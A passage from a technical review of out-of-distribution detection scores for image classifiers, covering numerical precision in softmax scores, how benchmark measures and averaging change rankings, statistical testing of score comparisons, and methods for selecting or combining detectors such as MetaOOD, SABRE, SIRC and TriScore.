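Limited numerical precision can erase differences between MSP scores. With two classes whose logits differ by g, MSP is 1/(1 + e^(−g)). An image with a gap of 18 has an MSP about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ below 1, and an image with a gap of 25 has one about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1. The common 32-bit format rounds both to exactly 1.0, so MSP ranks the two images equally. This happens at gaps above about 17 in 32-bit arithmetic, 8 in 16-bit and 37 in 64-bit.

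Jaeger and colleagues noticed the problem when MSP became much worse at detecting failures after they stored logits in 16-bit format to save disk space. Returning to 32 bits did not fully solve it. The table gives failure AUROC in percent on ordinary test images. BREEDS consists of ImageNet photographs sorted into broader classes.

| Network and dataset | Images with rounding errors, 32-bit | AUROC, 16-bit | AUROC, 32-bit | AUROC, 64-bit |
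|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 69.3 | 85.9 | 94.9 |
| Transformer, BREEDS | 52.6% | 72.7 | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 79.3 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 92.0 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

The transformer was more confident than the convolutional network, so more of its probabilities rounded to 1. Rounding in 32-bit arithmetic worsened results by nine points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. The effect on CIFAR-100 may have been small because rounding does no harm when the images tied at 1 are all correctly labelled.

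The maximum logit and energy do not have this ceiling, so 32-bit rounding alone can make MSP rank below them on a confident transformer. These measurements are for failure detection. For detecting new classes, MSP's loss in performance would depend on how many OOD images also reach a probability of 1.0.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit format before the softmax or dividing them by a temperature. A temperature of 2 turns gaps of 18 and 25 into 9 and 12.5, which 32-bit arithmetic can tell apart. With more than two classes, however, a new temperature can also change the order of images that were not tied. Another solution follows from writing MSP as 1/(1 + s), where

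$$s = \sum_{j \neq \max} e^{z_j - z_{\max}}$$

Ranking images by −s gives the same order as exact MSP, and 32-bit arithmetic can store very small values of s even though it cannot store probabilities so close to 1.

### Settings to report

A benchmark report should state:

- the exact network weights and architecture variant, with the accuracy measured in the test code;
- the search range for each hyperparameter and the value chosen for each network;
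- the source and number of validation images, and whether the same source appears in the test;
- the number of calibration images and how the researchers sampled them;
- the feature layer and any scaling of the features;
- the resizing, cropping and colour scaling of both ID and OOD images;
- the number format of the stored logits and of the softmax.

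## Turning results into a ranking

Researchers who agree on the networks, images and settings can still rank the scores differently, because the ranking depends on which measure they choose and how they average it over the table of results.

### Energy and GradNorm on one ResNet-50

In the CORE comparison by Yang and colleagues, energy had a slightly higher AUROC than GradNorm on the ImageNet-1K ResNet-50 (82.0% vs. 81.7%), but GradNorm had a much better FPR95 (54.9% vs. 67.7%, where lower is better). This can happen when two ROC curves cross, as they do for these two invented scores.

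| OOD images accepted | ID images accepted by P | ID images accepted by Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | 85% | 80% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% |

Joining the points with straight lines gives P an AUROC of about 83% and Q about 81%. But when each score keeps 95% of the ID images, P accepts 70% of the OOD images and Q accepts only 50%. The curves cross where both scores accept 40% of the OOD images and 87.5% of the ID images. Q is therefore better for a system that must keep nearly every ID image. If the system can reject many ID images, P is better, because it keeps 60% of them when only 10% of the OOD images are accepted, compared with 45% for Q.

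The average curves for energy and GradNorm must also cross. Energy does worse at 95% but has the larger area, so it must accept fewer OOD images than GradNorm at some other thresholds.

Which of the 17 scores ranks first overall also depends on the measure. CORE had the highest average AUROC over the five networks, but ComboOOD had the lowest average FPR95, at 58.7% against CORE's 59.2%.

### Distances between scores

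Hendrycks and Gimpel used AUROC because it does not require choosing a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise it for this, since a deployed system needs a threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure how far apart the ID and OOD scores are. Here are two invented detectors with scores between 0 and 1.

| | ID scores | OOD scores | AUROC | AUTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
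| Detector 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 | 100% | 0.15 |
| Detector 2 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.49 | 100% | 0.49 |

Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 works for detector 1. Detector 2 needs one between 0.50 and 0.51, so a small change in the scores after deployment could make its threshold stop working.

The last column is the measure that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). They plot the share of ID images rejected and the share of OOD images accepted against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. Lower is better, and a random detector gets 0.5. With higher scores meaning more familiar, the first area is one minus the average ID score and the second is the average OOD score, so

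$$\text{AUTC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \text{average ID score} + \text{average OOD score}\right)$$

AUTC therefore depends only on the two averages, and it can give a better score to a detector that orders the images worse. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared ODIN with SNGP, a method that trains a special kind of network, using CIFAR-10 as the training set. With Tiny ImageNet as OOD data, ODIN had the higher AUROC (99.1% against 97.4%). At a threshold that kept 95% of the ID images, ODIN accepted 4.3% of the OOD images and SNGP accepted 14.1%. SNGP still had the better AUTC, at 26.4% against 33.6% (lower is better).

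Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting 0.49 from each of detector 2's scores and dividing the results by 0.03 spreads them from 0 to 1 and improves its AUTC from 0.49 to 0.17, although the detector can still make the same decisions. Energy has no natural range from 0 to 1, so its AUTC relative to MSP would depend on the choice of rescaling. AUTC is therefore a poor measure for ranking post-hoc scores, though plotting the two error rates is still useful for choosing a threshold.

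They also object that many benchmarks set a separate threshold for each OOD dataset, which a deployed system cannot do. This happens with FPR95 when OOD is the positive class. The version of FPR95 used here sets the threshold on ID images alone, so that threshold is the same for every OOD dataset.

Results at a shared threshold can differ greatly between datasets. At one threshold, ODIN accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images but 50.9% of house-number images. A threshold chosen with CIFAR-100 as validation data reduced the latter to 17.0% but raised the share of rejected ID images from 5% to 19.6%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend reporting such results next to any measure that covers all thresholds.

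### Four ways to rank six scores

When a comparison covers several networks, the ranking also depends on how one combines their results. The table summarises how six scores from the CORE comparison perform across its five networks. AUROC and FPR95 are in percent, and the best value in each column is in bold.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Worst AUROC | Mean FPR95 | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | **82.2** | 75.9 | **60.7** | **1.8** |
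| ViM | 81.6 | **77.4** | 69.4 | 2.3 |
| Maximum logit | 81.0 | 77.2 | 66.6 | 2.9 |
| Energy | 80.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 | 3.6 |
| MSP | 79.2 | 74.4 | 71.0 | 4.6 |
| GradNorm | 58.7 | 39.3 | 80.6 | 5.8 |

ReAct ranks first on three of the four summaries but fourth by worst AUROC. ViM ranks first by worst AUROC and fourth by mean FPR95.

A mean lets one very good result make up for several ordinary ones. ViM ranks second by mean AUROC largely because it reached 89.6% on Swin-B, and without that network it falls behind the maximum logit. The worst result shows how badly a score can fail, but it depends on a single network and can only stay the same or fall as researchers test more networks.

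A score's mean rank is its AUROC rank among the six scores on each network, averaged over the networks. Tied scores each get the average of the places they share. ReAct ranks 1, 4, 1, 1 and 2, for a mean of 1.8. ViM ranks 2.5, 1, 2, 5 and 1, for a mean of 2.3.

Ranks stop one extreme result from dominating, but they discard the size of every difference. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, ReAct, energy, ViM and the maximum logit were within 0.2 points of each other, yet ReAct ranked first and the maximum logit fourth. GradNorm ranked last on Swin-B, 45 points behind energy, and would still have ranked last if it had trailed by 0.1 points.

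Mean rank also depends on which other scores are in the comparison. Suppose we add Mahalanobis distance and CoP, another feature-based score. Both have a lower mean AUROC than MSP, at 74.5% and 72.2%. But Mahalanobis distance beats ReAct on the WideResNet, and both added scores beat ReAct on Swin-B, so ReAct's mean rank worsens from 1.8 to 2.4. Neither beats ViM on any network, so ViM's mean rank stays at 2.3 and is now the best, although no result for ReAct or ViM has changed.

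Even this reversal depends on a small difference. On ViT-B/16, ViM had an AUROC of 77.4% and Mahalanobis distance had 77.2%. If Mahalanobis distance had done slightly better than ViM there, ViM's mean rank would have been 2.5 and ReAct would have kept the lead. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also uses mean rank, ordering 21 scores over 56 networks, so each score's position depends partly on how the other 20 perform.

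### The weight of related test sets

Each AUROC in the CORE comparison is an unweighted average over eight OOD datasets. For the CIFAR-100 networks, two of the eight are near-OOD and six are far-OOD, so far-OOD performance makes up three quarters of the average. On the ResNet-18, the average hides a large difference between energy and ViM.

| Score | Near-OOD, two sets | Far-OOD, six sets | Average of eight sets | Average of the two groups |
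|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 79.8 | 80.5 | 80.3 | 80.1 |
| ViM | 74.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 78.2 |

The scores tie if every dataset has equal weight. If near-OOD and far-OOD images have equal weight instead, energy leads by two points. Zhang and colleagues avoid this choice by reporting the two groups separately.

Some test sets also largely repeat each other. The six far-OOD sets include a resized version of LSUN and iSUN, another collection of scenes. Yang and colleagues list results on both for seven scores, and each score's AUROC differs by at most 1.1 points between the two. Including both therefore gives this kind of image nearly double weight. Without iSUN, energy leads ViM by about 0.3 points on the remaining seven sets. If the resized LSUN is also removed, energy leads by about 0.6.

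Researchers may be tempted to treat eight test sets as eight independent trials, but related sets carry less information than that. If n results each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + (n-1)\rho\right]$$

With eight results and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average is about as precise as one from 1.8 independent results. More test sets of the same kind would help little, because the variance of the average can never fall below ρσ², which here is half the variance of a single result. All eight results also come from the same trained network, so an unusual training run can affect all of them.

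### Differences between training runs

A random seed sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training images, so results vary between training runs. Zhang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network three times. MSP's average AUROC was about half a point higher than energy's on near-OOD images, with standard deviations of 0.25 points for MSP and 0.46 for energy. Energy's average was about half a point higher on far-OOD images, but its standard deviation was 0.9 points. Three runs are too few to settle which score is better when the differences are this small.

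Reporting a separate standard deviation for each score can also make a comparison look less certain than it is. Suppose MSP has AUROCs of 90%, 88% and 86% on three networks, while energy has 89%, 87% and 85%. Each score's AUROC has a standard deviation of two points, but MSP is one point higher on every network. Researchers can compute post-hoc scores on the same frozen networks, so they should calculate the difference on each network and report how much it varies.

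ImageNet comparisons often use a single downloaded network. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compared five DenseNet-121s trained independently on ImageNet-1K. All five classified in-distribution images well, but with several detectors, FPR95 and AUROC varied widely from one network to another. Two training runs with similar accuracy can therefore give different detection results.

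The problem also occurs with text classifiers. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) points out that earlier studies mostly chose the best method using only one model, so their conclusions might hold only for that model. Its experiments used three seeds and saved each model at six points, from 1,000 to 20,000 fine-tuning steps. Mahalanobis results differed between saved versions of the same model.

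Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how often chance determines which method ranks first. They repeatedly divided a dataset's classes at random into known and new ones, trained a ResNet-18 on the known classes, and tested whether it could detect the new ones. Published comparisons usually average three to five such trials. Kirchheim and colleagues ran 1,000 for each method on each dataset. They then drew five results per method, recorded which method had the best average, and repeated this process 10,000 times.

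ODIN usually had the best chance of winning, but OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax that adds an "other" class, and MSP with rescaled logits also won often. Which of the three won a five-trial experiment depended largely on luck. Ordinary MSP usually lost, but on Tiny ImageNet, with a measure that focuses on how many rejected images are really OOD, all five methods in the study had more than a 15% chance of winning.

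They also counted how many trials it took to find a statistically significant difference between two methods. Five or fewer were enough for only six combinations of dataset and method pair, and for several others even 1,000 were not enough. They used Welch's t-test, which treats the two methods' results as separate samples. Comparing post-hoc scores on the same networks removes the variation that the scores share, so it may need fewer trials.

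### The Friedman test and tied groups

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of scores that they cannot distinguish statistically, rather than one winner. They first use the Friedman test to check whether the scores' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose four scores have these ranks on six independently trained networks.

| Network | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
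| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Rank sum | 9 | 12 | 16 | 23 |

If the scores were equally good, each would have an expected rank sum of 15. With n networks, k scores and rank sums R_j, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_j \left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{12}{120}\,(36 + 9 + 1 + 64) = 11.0$$

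Chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 about 5% of the time, so at least one score probably differs from the others, but the test doesn't show which one.

Conover's procedure then compares the scores in pairs. Two scores differ significantly at the 5% level if their rank sums differ by more than

$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{2\left(nA - \sum_j R_j^2\right)}{(n-1)(k-1)}} = 2.13\,\sqrt{\frac{2\,(1080 - 1010)}{15}} \approx 6.5$$

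where A is the sum of all the squared ranks, here 180, and t is the 5% critical value of Student's t distribution with (n − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. A and B differ by 3 and B and C by 4, so neither difference is significant. A and C differ by 7, which is significant, and D differs significantly from all three.

A tied group is a set of scores in which no pair differs significantly, and to which no other score can be added without breaking this rule. Here the groups are A with B, B with C, and D alone. B belongs to two groups because a tie only means that the test found no clear difference. With six networks, the test could easily miss a real difference.

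Running many pairwise tests also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare 22 scores, which makes 231 pairs. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the scores were equal. Holm's correction reduces the risk of false differences by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest and applying the strictest limit to the smallest.

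| Pair | Difference in rank sum | p-value | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 14 | 0.0004 | 0.05/6 = 0.008 |
| B and D | 11 | 0.003 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 |
| A and C | 7 | 0.037 | 0.05/4 = 0.013 |
| C and D | 7 | 0.037 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 |
| B and C | 4 | 0.21 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 |
| A and B | 3 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

The procedure stops at the comparison of A and C, the first whose p-value is above its limit, so only the first two differences remain significant. The leading group grows from A and B to A, B and C, and C now also ties with D.

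Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not correct the groups in their main results for multiple comparisons. When they applied Holm's correction as a check, every leading group kept all its original members. A score's inclusion in a leading group is therefore more reliable than the exclusion of the scores outside it. Groups were also larger with FPR95, averaging 4.1 members compared with 2.5 for AUGRC, so FPR95 distinguished fewer scores.

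The Friedman test assumes that the rows of the table are independent. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use separate rows for different OOD datasets and for AURC and AUGRC, but two rows can come from the same networks and even the same images. Related rows can make a difference look more certain than it is. Significance also does not measure the size of a difference, because a score that beats the others by 0.1 points on every network gets the same ranks as one that beats them by ten.

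## Choosing a score for a particular system

Someone with one trained classifier needs a score that works on that classifier for the inputs it will receive, whether or not the score's ranking holds across networks. They can learn more about this by testing scores on a few hundred suitable images than from a published average.

### A procedure for one classifier

1. Write down which inputs the system must reject: new classes only, all of the classifier's errors, or everything that looks different from the training images.
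2. Collect labelled ID images that took no part in training, and examples of the shifts that could plausibly occur, such as new products or a dirty lens. Set some of the shifts aside for step 6, a whole class or source at a time.
3. Compute MSP in 64-bit precision. It has no settings to tune and is often hard to beat at catching the classifier's own errors.
4. Add one score from each other family, for example energy, GradNorm, Mahalanobis distance on scaled features, and a hybrid such as ViM. Tune them without the shifts set aside.
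5. Set each score's threshold on ID images, as the finished system will, and count each kind of mistake at that threshold.
6. Run the winner and MSP once on the shifts set aside.

Checking the chosen score on shifts set aside matters because a score can perform best on the images used to choose it and worse than others elsewhere. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that detector performance can vary significantly with the OOD dataset used for tuning. If the chosen score performs worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) on the shifts set aside, its lead was probably specific to the shifts used to choose it. MSP is then the safer choice, provided it rejects enough of the new images to be useful.

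Small samples make it hard to detect small differences between scores. With 100 new-class images, a measured FPR95 of 40% has a standard error of about five points. The threshold is also uncertain, because it is set by the lowest-scoring 5% of 200 ID images, which is only ten images. A lead of two or three points on samples this small doesn't justify choosing a more complicated score.

### Counting alarms at a recycling plant

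Suppose a recycling plant photographs 10,000 items a day and a classifier sorts them by type. Of these photographs, 100 (1%) show items from classes missing from the training set, such as gas canisters. The classifier labels 90% of the other 9,900 correctly, which leaves 8,910 right and 990 wrong. The plant sets a threshold that accepts 95% of these 9,900 in-distribution photographs and sends the remaining 495 to a person.

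Score P has an FPR95 of 40%, and score Q has one of 25%. Each rejects the 495 ID photographs it ranks lowest. The classifier mislabelled 345 of the photographs that P rejects and 195 of those that Q rejects.

| Photographs per day | Score P | Score Q |
|---|---|---|
| New-class items rejected | 60 | 75 |
| New-class items missed | 40 | 25 |
| Mislabelled ID items rejected | 345 | 195 |
| Correct predictions lost | 150 | 300 |
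| Total alarms | 555 | 570 |
| Wrong labels accepted, including new classes | 685 | 820 |

Q misses 15 fewer new-class items a day, so it has the better FPR95. But P stops 150 more of the classifier's own errors and rejects half as many correct predictions.

The workload is almost the same for both, and only about one alarm in eight or nine concerns a new class. A better score would not change this much, because the threshold rejects 5% of ID photographs whichever score is used. Even a score with an FPR95 of zero would raise 595 alarms, 495 of them for familiar items. To get fewer false alarms, the plant would have to accept more than 95% of ID photographs, and it would usually miss more new classes.

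The better score depends on how common and how harmful the new classes are. If each score's error rates stay the same, Q accepts fewer wrong labels than P once new classes make up more than about 9% of all photographs. At 1%, Q is the better choice only if accepting a new-class item does more than ten times as much harm as an ordinary mislabelling, which is plausible for a gas canister but not for a stray shoe.

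Published FPR95 figures may need converting before they are used in such a count. *TriScore* treats OOD as the positive class, so its average FPR95 of 57.8% on a Swin transformer would mean rejecting about 5,700 of the plant's 9,900 familiar items to catch 95 of the 100 new ones. For deployment, the paper instead recommends a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs, as the plant's does.

### Selecting from past results

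Automatic selection is meant to replace some of this testing. In *MetaOOD*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the AUROC of 11 detectors on pairs of ID and OOD datasets and gathered a short description of each dataset and detector. They used a language model to turn the descriptions into lists of numbers, then trained a regression model to predict performance from these numbers. For a new pair of datasets, the method picks the detector with the best predicted performance. This takes seconds and doesn't require running any detector on the new data.

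On 24 test pairs, the detectors MetaOOD chose did significantly better than those from 11 other selection rules, which included always using MSP and averaging all the detectors. Always using OpenMax, which had the best overall record, was a stronger alternative, but MetaOOD still did better (p = 0.018). GPT-4o mini chose OpenMax for every pair when Qin and colleagues gave it the same descriptions.

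In the full results, OpenMax was within three points of the best detector for both the CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet network on five OOD sets used with ImageNet-scale classifiers. For a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, OpenMax trailed Mahalanobis distance by five to nine points. The latter's AUROC was above 99%, probably because colour photographs look nothing like the training images. Much of the possible gain from selecting a detector therefore came from a case where image style alone is enough to identify the OOD images.

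MetaOOD assumes that the user can describe the future OOD images and that they resemble a dataset in its records. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without similar past data, and they would like a later version to be able to output "I do not know". The descriptions can also be inaccurate. The description of SSB-hard lists birds, aircraft and cars, but the OpenOOD dataset of that name contains 980 varied classes from ImageNet-21K.

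No description covers the classifier, although the best score depends on it. The shortlist predictor by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier uses measurements of the classifier but no information about the shift. *M3OOD* (2025) extends MetaOOD's design to multimodal data and also relies on past results.

### Selecting from labelled deployment images

*SABRE* measures detectors on labelled images from the setting where the system will run. It applies a pool of nine detectors to CLIP and similar networks. The main test moves from everyday photographs to microscope images of bowel tissue, with five known tissue types and three new ones.

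Some scores that worked well with iNaturalist as OOD data did worse than chance on tissue images. On one CLIP network, the AUROC of MSP fell from 87.9% to 29.9%, so it usually ranked new tissue types as more familiar than known ones. Energy fell from 98.5% to 43.6%, but Mahalanobis distance fell only from 93.1% to 79.6%.

SABRE first estimates each detector's AUROC, A, on 150 labelled images, half of them from new classes, and gives the detector a weight of

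$$w = \max(0,\; 2A - 1)$$

A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, one with 60% gets 0.2, and one at or below 50% gets zero. For each new image, a language model chooses which detector to run next, up to a total of three. A second model summarises the evidence so far, and a third manages the weights and records past failures. The final score is the weighted average of the detectors' scores on a common scale.

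The table compares this system with simpler methods on the tissue images.

| Method | Detectors run per image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest detector alone | 1.0 | 79.9% |
| All nine, weighted by reliability | 9.0 | 78.7% |
| Detectors picked at random, with SABRE's weights | 2.3 | 76.6% |
| Full SABRE system | 2.6 | 76.3% |
| All nine, equal weights | 9.0 | 68.6% |

The gain comes from the weights, since choosing detectors at random worked as well as letting a language model choose them. The best single detector beat every combination. *SABRE* objects that nobody deploying a system can know in advance which detector will be best, but the same 150 labelled images can be used to estimate this. The five detectors based on feature density had AUROCs between 75.1% and 79.6% in the initial comparison, so picking the wrong one would have lowered AUROC by less than five percentage points. For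 a single system, testing the detectors on a labelled sample and keeping the best one is simpler than combining them and probably about as good.

The full system did beat the best single detector in one case, by 81.9% to 80.4%, with a larger network and tissue images from other scanners. On stomach tissue from an unrelated source, the best detector for the smaller network reached only 52.1%, so there was no useful detector to select.

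SABRE also needs labelled examples of new classes. In the tissue test, the calibration and test images were different but showed the same three new tissue types, so the results don't show how well the weights would work on a fourth type.

### When adding scores helps

If no single score wins, a user may want to add several together. A simple model gives the conditions under which this works. Suppose two scores each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID and OOD images. The ID average is higher by d₁ for one score and d₂ for the other, and the scores have a correlation of ρ within each group. The AUROC of their sum is then

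$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d_1 + d_2}{2\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table starts with a score whose AUROC is 80% and adds a second one.

| Second score | Correlation | AUROC of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC 80% | 0 | 88% |
| AUROC 80% | 0.75 | 82% |
| AUROC 80%, but ten times the spread | 0 | 82% |
| AUROC 50% | 0 | 72% |
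| AUROC 30% | 0 | 59% |

Combining two good scores helps most when they fail on different images. Yang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.75 between NNGuide's two parts in one test, and at that level the gain almost disappears. The gain also shrinks if one score has a much larger spread and dominates the sum, so CORE standardises its parts before adding them.

Adding a chance-level score to a good one gives a worse result than using the good score alone, and adding a reversed score makes it even worse. This fits the poor result of SABRE's equal-weight average. Qin and colleagues also found that averaging all 11 detectors worked poorly, and suggest that some consistently weak detectors were responsible.

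### SIRC for errors and new classes together

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, designed a combination for systems that must reject both new classes and the classifier's own errors. Feature-based scores can help with new classes but carry little information about whether a label is correct. Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), therefore gives the feature score a large effect only when its value is unusually low:

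$$\text{SIRC} = -(S_{\max} - S)\left(1 + e^{-(F-a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma$$

Here S is a softmax-based score, S_max is its highest possible value, and F is the feature score, with mean μ and standard deviation σ on ID images. SIRC needs no OOD data to set these values.

If S is MSP, S_max is 1. For an image with an average feature score, the second factor is 1 + e⁻³, or 1.05, so the ranking stays close to MSP's. If the feature score is five standard deviations below average, the factor is 8.4. An image with an MSP of 0.95 then scores −0.42, the same as an image with an MSP of 0.60 and an average feature score. But an image with an MSP of exactly 1 always scores 0, the maximum, whatever its feature score.

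Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD sets. Their FPR95 uses a threshold that keeps 95% of correctly labelled ID images. The last two columns below show the total number of wrong labels the system would accept in 10,000 inputs, calculated from their average rates, including the classifier's 19% error rate. The residual is the feature score from ViM, and entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability over the classes.

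| Score | FPR95, own errors | FPR95, new classes | Wrong labels accepted, 1% new classes | Wrong labels accepted, 20% new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 1,024 | 1,658 |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 1,349 | 1,768 |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 1,509 | 1,951 |
| SIRC, MSP and residual | 52.1% | 35.0% | 1,015 | 1,492 |
| SIRC, entropy and residual | 54.0% | 30.1% | 1,047 | 1,422 |

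Energy and ViM detect new classes better than MSP but accept more wrong labels in total, even when a fifth of the inputs are from new classes. SIRC with MSP improves on MSP in both cases. SIRC with entropy does best when new classes are common but slightly worse than MSP when they are rare. Some of its advantage comes from entropy itself, which has a new-class FPR95 of 38.2% without a feature score.

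Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of new classes and the relative penalties for the two kinds of mistake. MSP was best when the classifier's own errors accounted for most of the total penalty, and other methods improved relative to it as new classes became more important.

SIRC limits how much a bad component score hurts detection. On colonoscopy video frames, the residual had an AUROC of 38%, well below chance. ViM, which adds the residual to energy, had an FPR95 of 44.6% there, compared with 14.2% for energy alone. SIRC with entropy had an FPR95 of 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone.

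It still did worse than plain energy on those frames, and the gap was larger on microscope images of colorectal tissue, where its FPR95 was 20.4% compared with 5.0% for energy. All of these tests used convolutional networks, so a user with a transformer would have to check whether the feature score helps on that model.

### TriScore on four networks

*TriScore* combines three signals from a frozen classifier. The first is the energy score after subtracting each class's average logit. The second, the boundary probe, estimates how far an image's features would have to move before the top class lost its lead. It divides the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four by the size of that gap's gradient with respect to the features. The third measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is mirrored or slightly cropped.

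The method standardises each signal using at most 5,000 ID images, then takes a weighted average of the signals. A signal gets more weight the further it lies beyond its usual ID range. If energy is 1.2 standard deviations beyond that range and the other two signals are within theirs, energy gets 79% of the weight.

The main test used adversarial images, which are ImageNet photographs with small changes designed to make the classifier misclassify them. The table gives AUROC in percent, first averaged over ten kinds of attack and then for ordinary OOD images.

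| Network | Attacked: MSP | Attacked: best of 15 other scores | Attacked: TriScore | Ordinary OOD: MSP | Ordinary OOD: TriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 62.1 | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| RegNet | 61.4 | 71.1 | 72.0 | 87.1 | 89.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 80.0 |
| Swin-T | 60.0 | 65.4 | 65.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 |

TriScore has the highest AUROC on attacked images for all four networks, although it leads the next-best score by less than two points. Its consistency is an advantage because the next-best score changes between networks. But with an AUROC of 62% to 72%, TriScore still misses many attacked images. The attacks also targeted only the classifier, and TriScore does not withstand an attacker who targets the detector as well.

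On ordinary OOD images, seven of the 15 other scores have a higher average AUROC than TriScore, which averages 82.7%. The highest is CADRef, a feature-based score, at 87.1%. MSP averages 82.3% and beats TriScore on two of the four networks. The boundary probe largely repeats the information in MSP on unaltered ID images, which may explain why the combination adds little here.

Combining signals did not always help on attacked images either. On ResNet-50, where ordinary energy had an AUROC of only 54.6%, the boundary probe alone did better than the full combination. TriScore also needs three forward passes and three partial backward passes per image, while MSP needs one forward pass, so a user should compare the combination with each of its parts before accepting the extra computation.
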